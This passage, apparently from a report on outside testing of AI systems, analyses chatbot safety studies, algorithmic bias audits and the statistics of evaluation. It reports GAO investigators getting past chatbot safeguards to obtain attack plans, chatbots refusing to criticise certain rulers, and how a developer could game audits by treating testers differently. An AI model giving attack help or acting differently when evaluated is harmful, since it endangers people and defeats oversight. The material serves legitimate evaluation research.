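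Claude's answers illustrate the more than twofold gap in refusals. Claude would write a pamphlet criticising Donald Trump or King Charles III, but not one criticising Thailand's king, Saudi Arabia's crown prince or China's leader. The test placed the user in Australia, where no Thai law stops people from criticising the Thai king, so a refusal can't be excused as obedience to local law.

Comparable governments are much harder to find than comparable names. Britain and Thailand both have kings, but they differ in many other ways, including how much English-language satire about each king exists for a model to learn from. The Board said it could not determine why the models refused. It suggested that they might have picked up biases from their training data, or that companies had weighed their legal risks. The Associated Press had asked several of the companies for comment when it published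 the story.

The small number of repeats weakens conclusions about any one model, as the Board conceded. The overall difference is more reliable because it combines ten models, but it applies only to English. The *Nature* study of chatbot answers in several languages suggests that the answers could change in Thai or Arabic.

### Posing as a user

Some claims are about how a product treats a particular kind of person, such as a child. Researchers can seldom ask real children to discuss suicide with a chatbot, so they create accounts for invented ones. Creating these accounts has often been easy. PBS reported that when the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) first tested ChatGPT this way, a new user only had to enter a birthdate that made them at least 13. One legal risk of this method is that companies' terms often forbid accounts with false details.

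#### The CCDH and CNN study

On 11 March 2026, CCDH and CNN published a study of whether chatbots would help a teenager plan violence. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reports that the two organisations created two accounts for 13-year-olds, one in the United States and one in Ireland. They then tested ten chatbots with 18 scenarios covering school shootings, political assassinations and bombings of places of worship. The tests produced 720 responses.

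The researchers graded whether each response gave practical help and whether it discouraged violence. On average, about 75% of responses gave practical help and 12% discouraged violence, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*.

| Chatbot | Result |
|---|---|
| Perplexity | Helped in 100% of responses |
| Meta AI | Helped in 97% |
| ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek, Character.AI and Replika | Each helped in more than half |
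| Snapchat's My AI | Refused in more than half |
| Claude | Refused in more than half and discouraged violence in 76% |

Most of the responses that discouraged violence came from Claude. If all ten chatbots gave the same number of responses, the other nine discouraged violence about 5% of the time on average. Character.AI's chatbots encouraged it in seven responses.

Meta told CNN that it had taken steps to fix the problem. Google and OpenAI said they had introduced new models since the tests, which took place in November and December 2025. The percentages do describe older versions, but newer models aren't necessarily safer. CCDH had earlier compared two generations of ChatGPT's models on prompts about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and drugs. Its slides on Better Internet for Kids (2026), a European website about children's online safety, show harmful content in 53% of GPT-5's responses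 and 43% of GPT-4's. A company that says its new model has solved the problem should therefore publish its results on the same prompts.

The complaint about leading prompts is weak in this case because the prompts gave the chatbots extra reasons to refuse. According to ASIS International, an association for security professionals, the researchers included clues to the user's motives, such as racist remarks or the vocabulary of misogynist internet forums. A real attacker seeking help would probably have hidden those clues.

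CCDH, which campaigns for tighter rules on technology companies, decided what counted as practical help, and a stricter definition might have lowered the 75% average considerably. Its campaigning is much less likely to explain the gap between Perplexity and Claude, since the same people judged both. The gap is also too wide to result from the small number of repeats, though 72 responses from 18 scenarios would be too few to rank chatbots with similar scores.

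The most serious objection is that the study had no baseline. Some of the help, such as campus maps and the address of a party's headquarters, is available through any search engine, but the ten products tested did not include an ordinary one. The study therefore shows how willing the chatbots were to help someone who appeared to intend violence, but not how much more dangerous they made that person. The objection doesn't apply to the seven responses that encouraged violence, because the problem with those was the encouragement itself.

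The results also show that the choice of product matters. Gizmodo calls My AI "just a ChatGPT wrapper", meaning a Snapchat app built on OpenAI's technology, but My AI refused most of the time and ChatGPT did not. The instructions and filters that a company adds to a model may explain the difference, which a researcher who only sent prompts through OpenAI's API would have missed.

#### The GAO's covert tests

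GAO, Congress's audit agency, wanted to know what a determined adult could get from chatbots, while CCDH tested how a chatbot would respond to a teenager who more or less announced a violent plan. In spring 2026, GAO investigators covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok at the request of Senator Maggie Hassan. They randomly assigned each platform either a bombing scenario or an attack on the electricity grid, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026).

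All four platforms produced information that could help someone carry out an attack, including targets, timing and methods, each in less than 12 hours. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released to the public on 18 November, says that the prompts set off safeguards in every case. The platforms refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts. The investigators got past these safeguards with techniques that were already common. They then used research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including the commander of a fire department's bomb squad, to check whether the plans were feasible.

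The investigators tested each platform only once. One success shows that a platform's safeguards can fail against a person with some skill and patience, but not how often they fail. GAO acknowledges that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience. The study also can't be used to rank the companies, because the platforms faced different scenarios and GAO did not reveal which platform produced which plan. Random assignment did at least stop the investigators from giving the easiest scenario to a platform they expected to fail.

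Leading prompts were appropriate here, since the purpose was to find out what happens when somebody pushes. The grader is also less of a concern than in CCDH's study, because GAO is a non-partisan agency and asked outside specialists about the plans. GAO reasonably withheld details to avoid helping attackers, but this prevents independent researchers from checking whether the plans were as good as GAO says.

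GAO agreed that the information was not new, but said that the platforms had put it together in hours instead of weeks or months. This is a plausible account of what AI adds. The best way to measure the time saved would have been to have a second team do the same task with only a search engine. That comparison would also have shown whether the AI plans were better or just quicker to produce.

Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, told GAO that they test their systems continually and use several layers of security. All four said they had improved their models and safeguards since the spring. About seven months passed between the tests and the publication of the results, longer than for the CCDH study, so the objection that the tested versions were outdated is strong here. GAO gave its findings to the companies on request so they could repeat the attack on their current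 models, but outsiders can't do that from the redacted report.

The companies' point about layers also deserves some weight. A suspended account inconveniences a government investigator, but the records it leaves could lead police to a real attacker. The test measured what the platforms produced and did not examine what a company or the police might do next.

#### Common Sense Media and ChatGPT for Teens

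OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026, a collection of settings and filters that the company turns on for accounts it knows or suspects belong to users aged 13 to 17. OpenAI promised stronger protections, including alerts to parents about dangerous conversations and a study mode that helps with homework without simply giving the answer.

Common Sense Media had already tested how ChatGPT behaved towards teenagers in July and early August. After the launch, it confirmed that the new mode was active on the same kinds of accounts and sent the same prompts again. *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026), by Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, reports more than 4,000 prompts in total. The earlier tests provide the baseline that CCDH's study lacked, although OpenAI might have changed other parts of ChatGPT during the same weeks.

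The Institute rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18. Common Sense Media had previously called ChatGPT a moderate risk. Some protections did work: ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play, and Fried (2026), in *Not safe for kids*, reports that it generally did not give instructions for suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. The main failures were elsewhere:

- After the launch, ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the occasions when the testers thought it should have referred a teenager to crisis support.
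- It fell below the Institute's 95% pass mark on three of the five most severe kinds of harm.
- On more than a dozen new accounts with a linked parent, testers discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour without setting off an alert.
- Teenagers could leave study mode during hours that a parent had set for it.
- Accounts registered to adults stayed in adult mode, even when the user repeatedly claimed to be 13.

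OpenAI said that the testing did not reflect how its safeguards work. Its most specific reply was about the alerts. Linking a parent's account to a teenager's can take several hours, and OpenAI said that much of the testing took place before linking had finished. OpenAI was more tentative in its statement to the Associated Press, reported in ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), saying that most of the testing "may have" ended before the parental controls were active.

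The Institute's testers did receive alerts on accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics, and the Institute concluded that alerts depend on a build-up of such conversations. But those accounts were also old enough for linking to have finished, so the result fits OpenAI's explanation too. Testers could decide between the two explanations by repeating the test with a newly linked account, confirming that the controls are active and waiting two days before sending the messages. Until someone does this, the finding about alerts is the least secure in the assessment. Even if OpenAI is right, a parent who has just set up the controls could go several hours without the protection they expect.

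On crisis referrals, OpenAI replied that its larger body of data showed ChatGPT displaying helpline details to under-18s more often than before. The Institute measured the share of cases needing a referral that got one. Both findings can be true, because ChatGPT could show helplines more often and still miss a quarter of those cases. OpenAI's data would be more useful if the company published this share as well as the increase. The Institute's figure depends on its testers' opinion of when a referral was necessary.

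OpenAI confirmed the Institute's finding that teenagers can leave study mode, and said it had designed the mode that way after consulting teenagers and education experts. The dispute is about what OpenAI had promised. Whether the feature is defective depends on whether a parent would reasonably take "Study Hours" to mean that teenagers can't leave the mode.

OpenAI also said that its system for estimating age deliberately uses several signals and may take up to two weeks. The Institute tested for "many days", so an account could have stayed in adult mode because the system had not yet finished. Still, OpenAI's explanation means that a 13-year-old who registers as an adult may spend up to two weeks with weaker protections than ChatGPT for Teens provides, though OpenAI says it adds some safeguards during that time.

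The Institute published this assessment seven weeks after the launch and used thousands of prompts, so outdated versions and few repeats are weak objections to it. The Institute's interests are more complicated than CCDH's. Common Sense Media campaigns on children's safety, which could make it rate products harshly, but it also receives money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it rates. The Institute discloses its industry funding and says it has full control over what it publishes. A funder's influence would normally push towards a kinder rating, so the money gives little reason to doubt this bad one. The funding would matter more if the Institute had rated ChatGPT well, or when a parent compares OpenAI's rating with that of a company that gives Common Sense Media nothing.

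## Collecting records of how systems treated people

When Common Sense Media reported that ChatGPT had missed crisis referrals, OpenAI replied with its own larger body of data, which the testers could not see. Records of actual use show what a system did to real people, rather than how it handles inputs invented for a test. If the records are complete or a random sample, they also show how often it did so.

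Evaluators who work from records do not control the inputs. The people in the records differ in many ways, unlike a matched pair, so it is harder to tell why the system treated them differently. Evaluators also depend on whoever holds the records, which may be a public office, a customer of the developer, a platform or the users.

### Public records

COMPAS, made by Northpointe, scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to reoffend. American judges and probation officers increasingly used such tools in the 2010s. In 2013 Sarah Desmarais and Jay Singh reviewed 19 of them and found that most had been examined in only one or two US studies, often by the tool's own developers.

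ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the news organisation's 2016 check of the algorithm. Its reporters chose Broward County, Florida, because it was a large county that used COMPAS when deciding whom to release before trial, and because Florida has strong open-records laws. In response to a public records request, the sheriff's office gave them the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014. The reporters kept the 11,757 people scored before trial and used names and dates of birth to find their later arrests in public court records. They checked a random sample of 400 cases and found errors in just under 4%.

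They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, based on Northpointe's documents. They treated any score of 5 or more as "higher risk". They had a full two years of information for 7,214 people.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Of those not arrested again, share labelled higher risk (false positives) | 45% | 23% |
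| Of those arrested again, share labelled low risk | 28% | 48% |
| Of those labelled higher risk, share arrested again | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants, because those who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to get a higher-risk label. When the reporters counted only scores of 8 or more as higher-risk, the ratio rose to three, so the result did not depend on their choice of cutoff.

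Northpointe defended the scores with a different measure, as *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) recounts. The company argued that a given score meant much the same for either race, and the last row of the table broadly supports this claim.

Both sides can be right if the two groups reoffend at different rates. Suppose a tool assesses 100 people from each of two groups. In group A, 50 people will reoffend, and the tool flags 50 people, 40 of them correctly. In group B, 20 people will reoffend, and the tool flags 20, 16 of them correctly. In both groups, 80% of the flags are correct and the tool flags 80% of the reoffenders. But it wrongly flags 10 of the 50 people in group A who will not reoffend, or 20%, compared with 4 of the 80 in group B, or 5%.

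The general relationship is

false positive rate = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) ÷ v] × c

where p is the share of the group who reoffend, v is the share of flagged people who reoffend and c is the share of reoffenders the tool flags. If v and c are the same for two groups but p is not, the false positive rates have to differ. Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018), in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, cite proofs by Kleinberg and colleagues and by Chouldechova that no tool can satisfy both standards of fairness, except in special cases such as perfect prediction or equal reoffending rates.

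In ProPublica's data, the first term of the formula is 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants. The difference in rearrest rates alone would therefore make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9.

ProPublica's finding still matters. Judges need to know how far to trust a score, but defendants who would have stayed out of trouble also have reason to care about their chance of being labelled dangerous anyway, which was much higher for Black defendants. The finding does not show that COMPAS would score two otherwise identical people differently because of race. ProPublica came closer to testing this with a statistical model, in which Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score than white defendants of the same age and sex with similar criminal histories and later behaviour. However, the model could adjust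 only for what was in the records, and COMPAS also uses defendants' answers to a questionnaire.

Northpointe's defence also has a weakness, because it uses arrests as a stand-in for crimes. If the police arrest Black people more readily for the same behaviour, a score can predict arrests equally well for both races and still exaggerate the danger from Black defendants. Court records can't show whether this is happening, because they leave out crimes for which nobody was arrested.

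### A customer's data

A hospital can compare a proxy measure with what it is meant to represent. Many American health systems use software to pick out patients for programmes that provide extra nursing and appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), researchers worked with a large academic hospital to examine one widely used product, using data on 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015.

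The hospital automatically selected patients whose scores were in the top 3%. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same help. The researchers simulated a correction by replacing healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two were equally ill. This raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The abstract can be misread as saying that 46.5% of all Black patients would get extra help.

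The software predicted how much each patient would cost, without using race, and the hospital treated the prediction as a measure of need. Black patients cost $1,801 a year less on average than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they faced more obstacles to getting care. The predictions of cost were about equally accurate for both races, so the developer could truthfully have defended its scores much as Northpointe defended COMPAS, but the defence would have been weak because the hospital was using the scores to measure need.

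The hospital's cooperation could replace the developer's because the hospital held most of what an auditor needs: the insurance claims that went into the software, the scores that came out and the medical records of what happened next. The researchers also knew what the software was designed to predict, so they could look for the cause of the gap as well as its size. They trained new models on the same data. The highest-risk group was 14.1% Black when the model predicted cost and 26.7% Black when it predicted chronic conditions. This increase is a more realistic guide to what a better product could achieve than the simulated 46.5%, which assumed perfect knowledge of patients' health.

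Obermeyer and colleagues had no contact with the manufacturer until they had finished the study, took no money from it and signed no confidentiality agreement limiting what they could report. The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result, so the finding is unlikely to be peculiar to the one hospital they studied.

Few outside evaluations explain a system's behaviour so completely, but a hospital that expected embarrassment could have refused to take part. The researchers also could not publish the patients' data because of medical confidentiality, so they released their code and an artificial dataset with similar properties instead.

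### Scraping and browser add-ons

Many records on social media platforms are public, and researchers can copy thousands of them with a scraper. A scraper cannot collect users' feeds, because they are personalised, so researchers need volunteers to share them.

New York University's Ad Observatory asked Facebook users to install a browser extension that copied the advertisements they were shown. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin campaign group, used a similar add-on to record which posts Instagram placed in volunteers' feeds, and compared those posts with what the accounts the volunteers followed had posted. Facebook, which owns Instagram, objected to both projects. Volunteers' accounts have years of real activity behind them, whereas researchers who pose as users have to spend time and money making invented accounts look realistic.

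*Platform-supported Auditing of Social Media Algorithms for Public Interest* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2023) describes the practical limits of browser extensions. They generally work only on the desktop version of a site, but 98.3% of Facebook's users reach it through a phone app. Researchers also have to write a separate extension for each platform and repair it whenever the site changes.

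It is also hard to tell from records alone what caused a pattern in a feed. If women see fewer advertisements for a certain job, the platform's algorithm may be responsible, but other advertisers may have outbid the employer for women's attention, or women may use the site at different times. Latanya Sweeney found skewed advertisements in 2013, but researchers did not isolate the effect of a platform's own algorithm until 2019, when they ran a test in which they bought advertisements and controlled who could see them.

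### Counting Grok's images

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot built by X's owner xAI, to undress people in photographs. Grok posted the results publicly. On 22 January 2026 CCDH estimated that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in 11 days.

CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 Grok images, and its software flagged 12,995 of them (65%) as sexualised, according to figures in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Grok posted about 4.6 million images in the period, which suggests a total of about 3 million sexualised images.

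A different random sample would have given a slightly different estimate. The usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35 ÷ 20,000), or about 0.7 percentage points either way. That is roughly 30,000 of all the images, so sampling error alone would put the total between 2.97 and 3.03 million. The estimate for children is less precise because the sample contained only 101 sexualised images of them. For CCDH's figure of about 23,000, the range is about 19,000 to 28,000.

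The New York Times published a much lower estimate on the same day. In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) put the total at no less than 1.8 million of 4.4 million images, or 41%. They used one AI model to find images of women among 525,000 posts and another to judge whether those images were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. The two estimates differ by 1.2 million, about 40 times CCDH's margin of error.

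Part of the gap arises because the Times counted only women, while CCDH included men and children. In *Grok Unleashed*, a separate study by the European non-profit AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) collected 20,000 of Grok's images from 25 December to 1 January and found people in minimal clothing in 53% of them. Women made up 81% of the people in those images. If the same share applied to CCDH's three million images, about 2.4 million would have shown women.

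CCDH's classifier is another source of error. Red Hot Cyber's *The Grok scandal* (2026) reports that CCDH used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, with an F1 score of 95%. This score combines two kinds of mistake, flagging an innocent image and missing a sexualised one, without showing how common each is. If they were equally common, they would cancel out and CCDH's total would be right. If all the mistakes were wrongly flagged images, the true total would be about 2.7 million, and if all were missed images, it would be about 3.3 million.

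| Possible change to CCDH's estimate of 3 million | Approximate effect |
|---|---|
| Drawing a different random sample | 0.03 million either way |
| Leaving out 29 and 30 December, as the Times did | Up to 0.2 million lower |
| Correcting the classifier's mistakes | Up to 0.3 million either way |
| Counting only images of women | 0.6 million lower |

The remaining difference probably comes from how each organisation defined sexual images, and from the Times's decision to estimate conservatively. CCDH counted images of anyone in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. It did not look at users' requests, so it could not separate altered photographs of real people from images of invented ones. Some coverage therefore claimed more than the evidence showed. Red Hot Cyber called the images "sexually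 explicit", although ordinary swimwear is not explicit, and MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026) called them "deepfakes", which normally implies a real victim.

In a later study, *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) used a much narrower definition. They counted a case only if a user had explicitly asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok had complied. They used ten research accounts to collect two million public conversations between 19 February and 27 March, and could analyse 50,041 in which Grok had made an image. About 3% of these met the definition.

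The fall from 65% to 3% is due partly to the change in definition and partly to X restricting the feature in January. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) shows the share of images with people in minimal clothing dropping from about half to below 10% by 13 and 14 January. Nobody applied CCDH's definition to the spring images or the narrower definition to the new year images, so how much each change contributed is unknown.

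Fontana and colleagues also found that their classifier overcounted. It flagged 2,643 conversations, but a person who read all of them confirmed only 1,526. Without that check they would have reported 5.3% instead of 3%, a difference about 15 times their sampling error. Only one person did the checking, to limit how many people had to look at the images. In an earlier trial, three of the researchers had sometimes disagreed about whether an image was intimate or showed a real person. They excluded another 1,436 conversations because the images were no longer available. If X had deleted these because they were abusive, the true share could have been as high as 5.8%.

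Records also show things that researchers can't learn by posing as users. The confirmed cases of abuse came from 839 users, and the 170 who did it more than once accounted for 56% of the cases, so a company trying to reduce the abuse could have started with those accounts.

### Donated chatbot histories

Outsiders could count these images because everything Grok posts on X is public by default. MLex notes that CCDH's count covers only images shared there, so it leaves out images people made privately in Grok's own app and website. Conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are normally private too. Nobody outside the companies can draw a random sample of them or find out how many there are.

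The companies publish statistics about how people use their chatbots. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, object that these reports contain only summary figures, which outside researchers cannot reanalyse. Researchers can instead ask users for copies of their chat histories. ChatGPT has a button that exports an account's whole history, and European law gives people there a right to their data.

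Early projects were small. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) is based on the chat histories of 36 undergraduates at one American university, who received $10 each. For *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), 237 users of Character.AI exported their conversations with a browser extension the researchers had written. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 people requested their histories under European data protection law and gave them to the researchers.

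Roy Chowdhury and Garimella collected 202,590 conversations, dating from December 2022 to February 2026, from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They recruited and paid the donors through Clickworker, a website for small online jobs. A program on each donor's computer removed names and contact details before the upload. In every country, more than half of the conversations were for personal purposes, not work or study. The share of conversations in which people mainly expressed feelings or thoughts rose from a few per cent to about a fifth or more.

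Evaluators can use this material to judge the chatbot's real answers, as *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) does with the health conversations from the same four countries. They can also model test inputs on real questions, which would make it harder for a company to object that nobody talks to its product that way.

People who donate their records are unusual. Two-thirds of Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's donors were men, and all of them did paid online work. Most people decline when asked. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) drew on an earlier study in which 767 of 2,884 eligible participants completed the work and donated their ChatGPT histories. When the researchers returned to those 767 for a second study, they ended up with 425 histories, 15% of the original 2,884.

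Donors can also differ from other users in the trait being studied. *The Rise of AI Companions* found that people were more likely to donate if they were single, had used chatbots for longer or confided more in them, and less likely if they had higher well-being. An evaluator who ignored this would probably overestimate how unhappy Character.AI's users are. The paper uses a statistical model to correct for it, but the model can adjust only for characteristics that the researchers measured. People with the most embarrassing conversations have the most reason to keep them private, and a survey cannot easily measure how embarrassing someone's conversations are.

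Rare harms are the hardest to find this way. Suppose one ChatGPT user in 1,000 has had a conversation that put them in serious danger. Even if the 1,252 donors were a random sample of users, there would be a 29% chance (0.999¹²⁵²) that none of them had been in such a conversation. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in mid-2025, so about 700,000 of them would have been put in danger.

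## What outside tests can and cannot establish

If a chatbot gives a teenager tips for hiding an eating disorder, and other people get the same answer when they repeat the test, its developer may call the case rare or contrived but can't deny that it happens. A tester who gets only harmless answers has learned much less, because the next answer could be harmful. Harmless results only set an upper limit on how often the product fails, and that limit depends on the number of tests.

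### How much a clean record is worth

Suppose a product fails on a proportion p of all inputs of some kind, and a tester sends n of them, chosen independently. Each input has a chance of 1 − p of passing, so the chance that they all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out a value of p if it would have made the observed result less than 5% likely. The highest value they can't rule out therefore satisfies

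(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

To rule out a failure rate above 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, a tester needs about 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000 trials without a failure (the exact figure is 2,995). With 300 such trials, the tester can rule out only rates above 1%. Ruling out a rate one-tenth as high takes ten times as many trials, so the price of a trial limits what a small organisation can rule out.

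The actual failure rate could be far below the ceiling, or even zero. But if people have a million conversations of the tested kind each week, a ceiling of 1 in 1,000 allows for up to 1,000 failures a week. One failure in 3,000 trials would raise the ceiling to about 1 in 630, and the tester would then need about 4,750 trials in total, with no second failure, to bring it back to 1 in 1,000.

Similar trials give less information about a chatbot's failure rate than independent ones. In CCDH and CNN's study, each chatbot gave about 72 responses to 18 violent scenarios. If the responses were independent, a chatbot that passed all 72 could still have had a failure rate as high as about 4%. If it always reacted to the same scenario in the same way, the study would effectively have only 18 trials, and the failure rate could be as high as about 15%.

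The rule also assumes that the test inputs are a random sample of the inputs that matter. Outside evaluators can seldom get such a sample, because they don't know what people type. Suppose a tester sends a chatbot 3,000 short messages in English and gets no harmful answers. The rule then gives a ceiling of 1 in 1,000 for the failure rate. But if 1% of real conversations go on for hours, and the chatbot fails in a fifth of those, its overall failure rate is 1 in 500, twice that ceiling. Testing another 30,000 short messages would lower the calculated ceiling but still miss these failures.

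Casper and colleagues write that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system without additional assumptions. A tester who reports an upper limit should therefore explain where the test inputs came from and how closely they resemble real use.

Attackers choose their inputs deliberately rather than at random. A chatbot can refuse 999 of 1,000 ways of asking for bomb-making instructions and still help anyone who has learned the one that works. A single success like those of the Government Accountability Office's investigators is therefore more informative about determined attackers than a low failure rate on ordinary questions.

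### Random answers, silent updates and hidden parts

A model can give different answers to the same prompt, so a real failure can be hard to reproduce. If a prompt produces a harmful answer one time in ten, a company that tries it once has a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. It would need 29 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the failure. A company that says it could not reproduce a finding should therefore report how many times it tried, and testers should publish the number of attempts along with the worst answer.

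Developers can also change a product without renaming it or telling anyone. By AI Forensics' count, the share of Grok's images with people in minimal clothing fell from about half to below 10% in the first half of January 2026. A researcher who pooled equal numbers of images from before and after the change would have reported a rate of about 30%, which was wrong for both periods.

That change was too large to miss, but testers can easily overlook smaller ones. If an update cuts a failure rate from 10% to 5%, a tester needs about 435 trials before it and 435 after it for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Sending the same inputs at the start and end of a study partly guards against missing such a change. If the results differ by more than chance would explain, testers can report the two periods separately.

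An outside test can show that a chatbot's behavior has changed, but not what the company changed. Besides the model and its system prompt, a chatbot may have one filter that blocks messages before they reach the model and another that checks the model's output. A user who gets a refusal can't tell which part produced it. Casper and colleagues list this among the basic limits of black-box access, because engineers normally trace a fault by testing each component separately.

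In tests by CCDH and CNN in late 2025, ChatGPT mostly helped the supposed attacker, while Snapchat's My AI, which is built on OpenAI's technology, mostly refused. The difference could have come from Snapchat's own instructions and filters or from a different OpenAI model. Someone choosing between the two apps can ignore the cause, but a business that wants to build its own chatbot on OpenAI's models needs to know whether the caution comes with the model.

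Outside testers can occasionally infer from a system's behaviour why it responded as it did. Some of the platforms in the Government Accountability Office's tests removed information, which suggests that a check took place after the model had written its answer. Usually the behaviour doesn't reveal the cause. The Oversight Board, for instance, could not work out why models refused to criticise repressive governments, and a tester with black-box access has no reliable way to answer such questions. Asking the chatbot is also unreliable, because research cited by Casper and colleagues found that models' explanations of their own decisions tended not to match their actual reasoning.

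The app and the API can have different layers, so testers should limit their conclusions to whichever of the two they used.

### Treating testers differently

A developer has information that could identify a tester, including the account name, payment details and pattern of messages. If it recognised a tester, it could send that account to a more cautious model or add an instruction to be careful. It could also train the model on prompts the tester has already published, perhaps believing that this fixes the problem, and the model might then pass the old test but fail a reworded one.

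Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, analysed a form of cheating that doesn't even require the company to recognise a tester. In their setting, an auditor sends applications to a lender's model and records which ones it approves. The auditor wants to know the gap in approval rates between two groups:

μ = Pr(approved | group A) − Pr(approved | group B)

Random sampling measures this gap well. For a margin of error ε, the auditor needs on the order of 1 ÷ ε² queries, or about 400 per group for five percentage points. But after the audit, the lender can switch to any other model that gives the same answers to the applications the auditor sent.

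In a simple case adapted from theirs, a lender approves a fixed, known 60% of men. There are 800 possible kinds of female applicant. The auditor tests 400 of them at random, and the lender approves 240, which is also 60%, so the auditor reports no gap. The lender then keeps its answers to those 400 and rejects all the others. Its approval rate for women falls to 240 out of 800, or 30%, but an auditor who repeats the original queries will get the same answers.

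Yan and Zhang call an audit manipulation-proof if every model consistent with the recorded answers has a gap within ε of the auditor's estimate. Their method starts with all the models the company might be using. At each step, the auditor picks the query that minimises the number of further queries needed in the worst case, then rules out every model whose answer differs from the company's. The auditor stops when the remaining models' gaps span no more than 2ε, and reports the midpoint. Yan and Zhang prove that no deterministic method can guarantee the same accuracy with fewer queries in the worst case. Choosing the queries takes too much computation in practice, so they also designed a faster randomised version that needs somewhat more queries.

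The method assumes that the auditor knows what kinds of model the company might be using, which is reasonable for a simple credit-scoring formula but not for a chatbot. Yan and Zhang's general upper limit on the number of queries grows with (1 ÷ ε²) × ln N, where ε is the margin of error and N is the number of possible models. For a model with a billion weights, each stored in 16 bits, N is 2 to the power of 16 billion and ln N is about 11 billion. At a five-point margin, the limit is more than four trillion queries, which is too high to be useful in practice.

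Later work is no more encouraging. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) assumes a fixed number of queries, which is more realistic, and measures how much models that fit the answers can still differ. *Fairness Auditing* (2026) treats the audit as a contest between an auditor with a limited budget and a company with unlimited computing power. More queries and a stricter standard of fairness reduce the company's room for manipulation but don't eliminate it. The paper also cites a proof that, if the company's models are flexible enough, no method of choosing queries can beat uniform random sampling.

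All this assumes that the company gives testers and customers the same answer to the same input. A company that recognises testers as they work could treat them differently, and even the most carefully chosen queries would not reveal it. The best defence is for testers to look like customers. They can also check for special treatment with a matched-pair test, sending the same inputs from an account in their organisation's name and from ordinary accounts with no link to it, then comparing the failure rates. As with silent updates, they would need about 435 trials on each side to have a good chance of detecting the difference between failure rates of 5% and 10%.

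The theory shows that a company could single out outside testers, but it is no evidence that any AI developer has done so. Yan and Zhang cite a 2015 news report about Volkswagen as a real case of a company gaming its audits. Volkswagen's diesel cars carried software that recognised a laboratory emissions test and cut pollution during the test. A similar case in AI would be hard to document from outside, because a tester the company has recognised sees only good answers. Records donated by real users help, because the company's system produced those answers before the company knew that an evaluator would read them.

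### Does an evaluator need to see inside?

Casper and colleagues give five reasons why black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Cathy O'Neil, the founder of ORCAA, answered each one in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog, mathbabe. She called all five wrong, although she accepts three as facts and denies only that they are flaws.

| Casper and colleagues' objection | O'Neil's reply |
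|---|---|
| There are too many possible inputs to test, so auditors have to guess which ones matter and can miss unusual failures | She uses all the historical data she can get, and so sees how the system treated actual people |
| Auditors can't study components separately | True, but an audit is supposed to find out whether something is going wrong, not where |
| Results can mislead, because a system can pass simple tests for discrimination and still have biased reasoning | The reasoning doesn't matter if the system consistently passes a battery of tests |
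| Black-box methods of explaining a system's decisions are often unreliable | True, because explanations of algorithms are almost always nonsense, so auditors should test for harm |
| The results offer little help with fixing failures | True, but an auditor who was also paid for repairs would have a reason to look for fixable problems |

O'Neil is right about repairs as far as outside evaluators are concerned. They don't owe the developer engineering advice, and the public needs to know about a harm even if no one knows how to fix it. The two sides nearly agree about explanations, since neither trusts the ones that black-box methods produce. Casper and colleagues have a legal reason to want better ones, because in the European Union people harmed by an automated decision may have a right to an explanation.

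O'Neil's example for the second point is Optum's software, which underestimated the needs of Black patients. Obermeyer and colleagues detected that harm from hospital records, as she recommends. But they also traced it to the use of cost as a measure of need, without seeing the manufacturer's code, and this made their audit much more useful.

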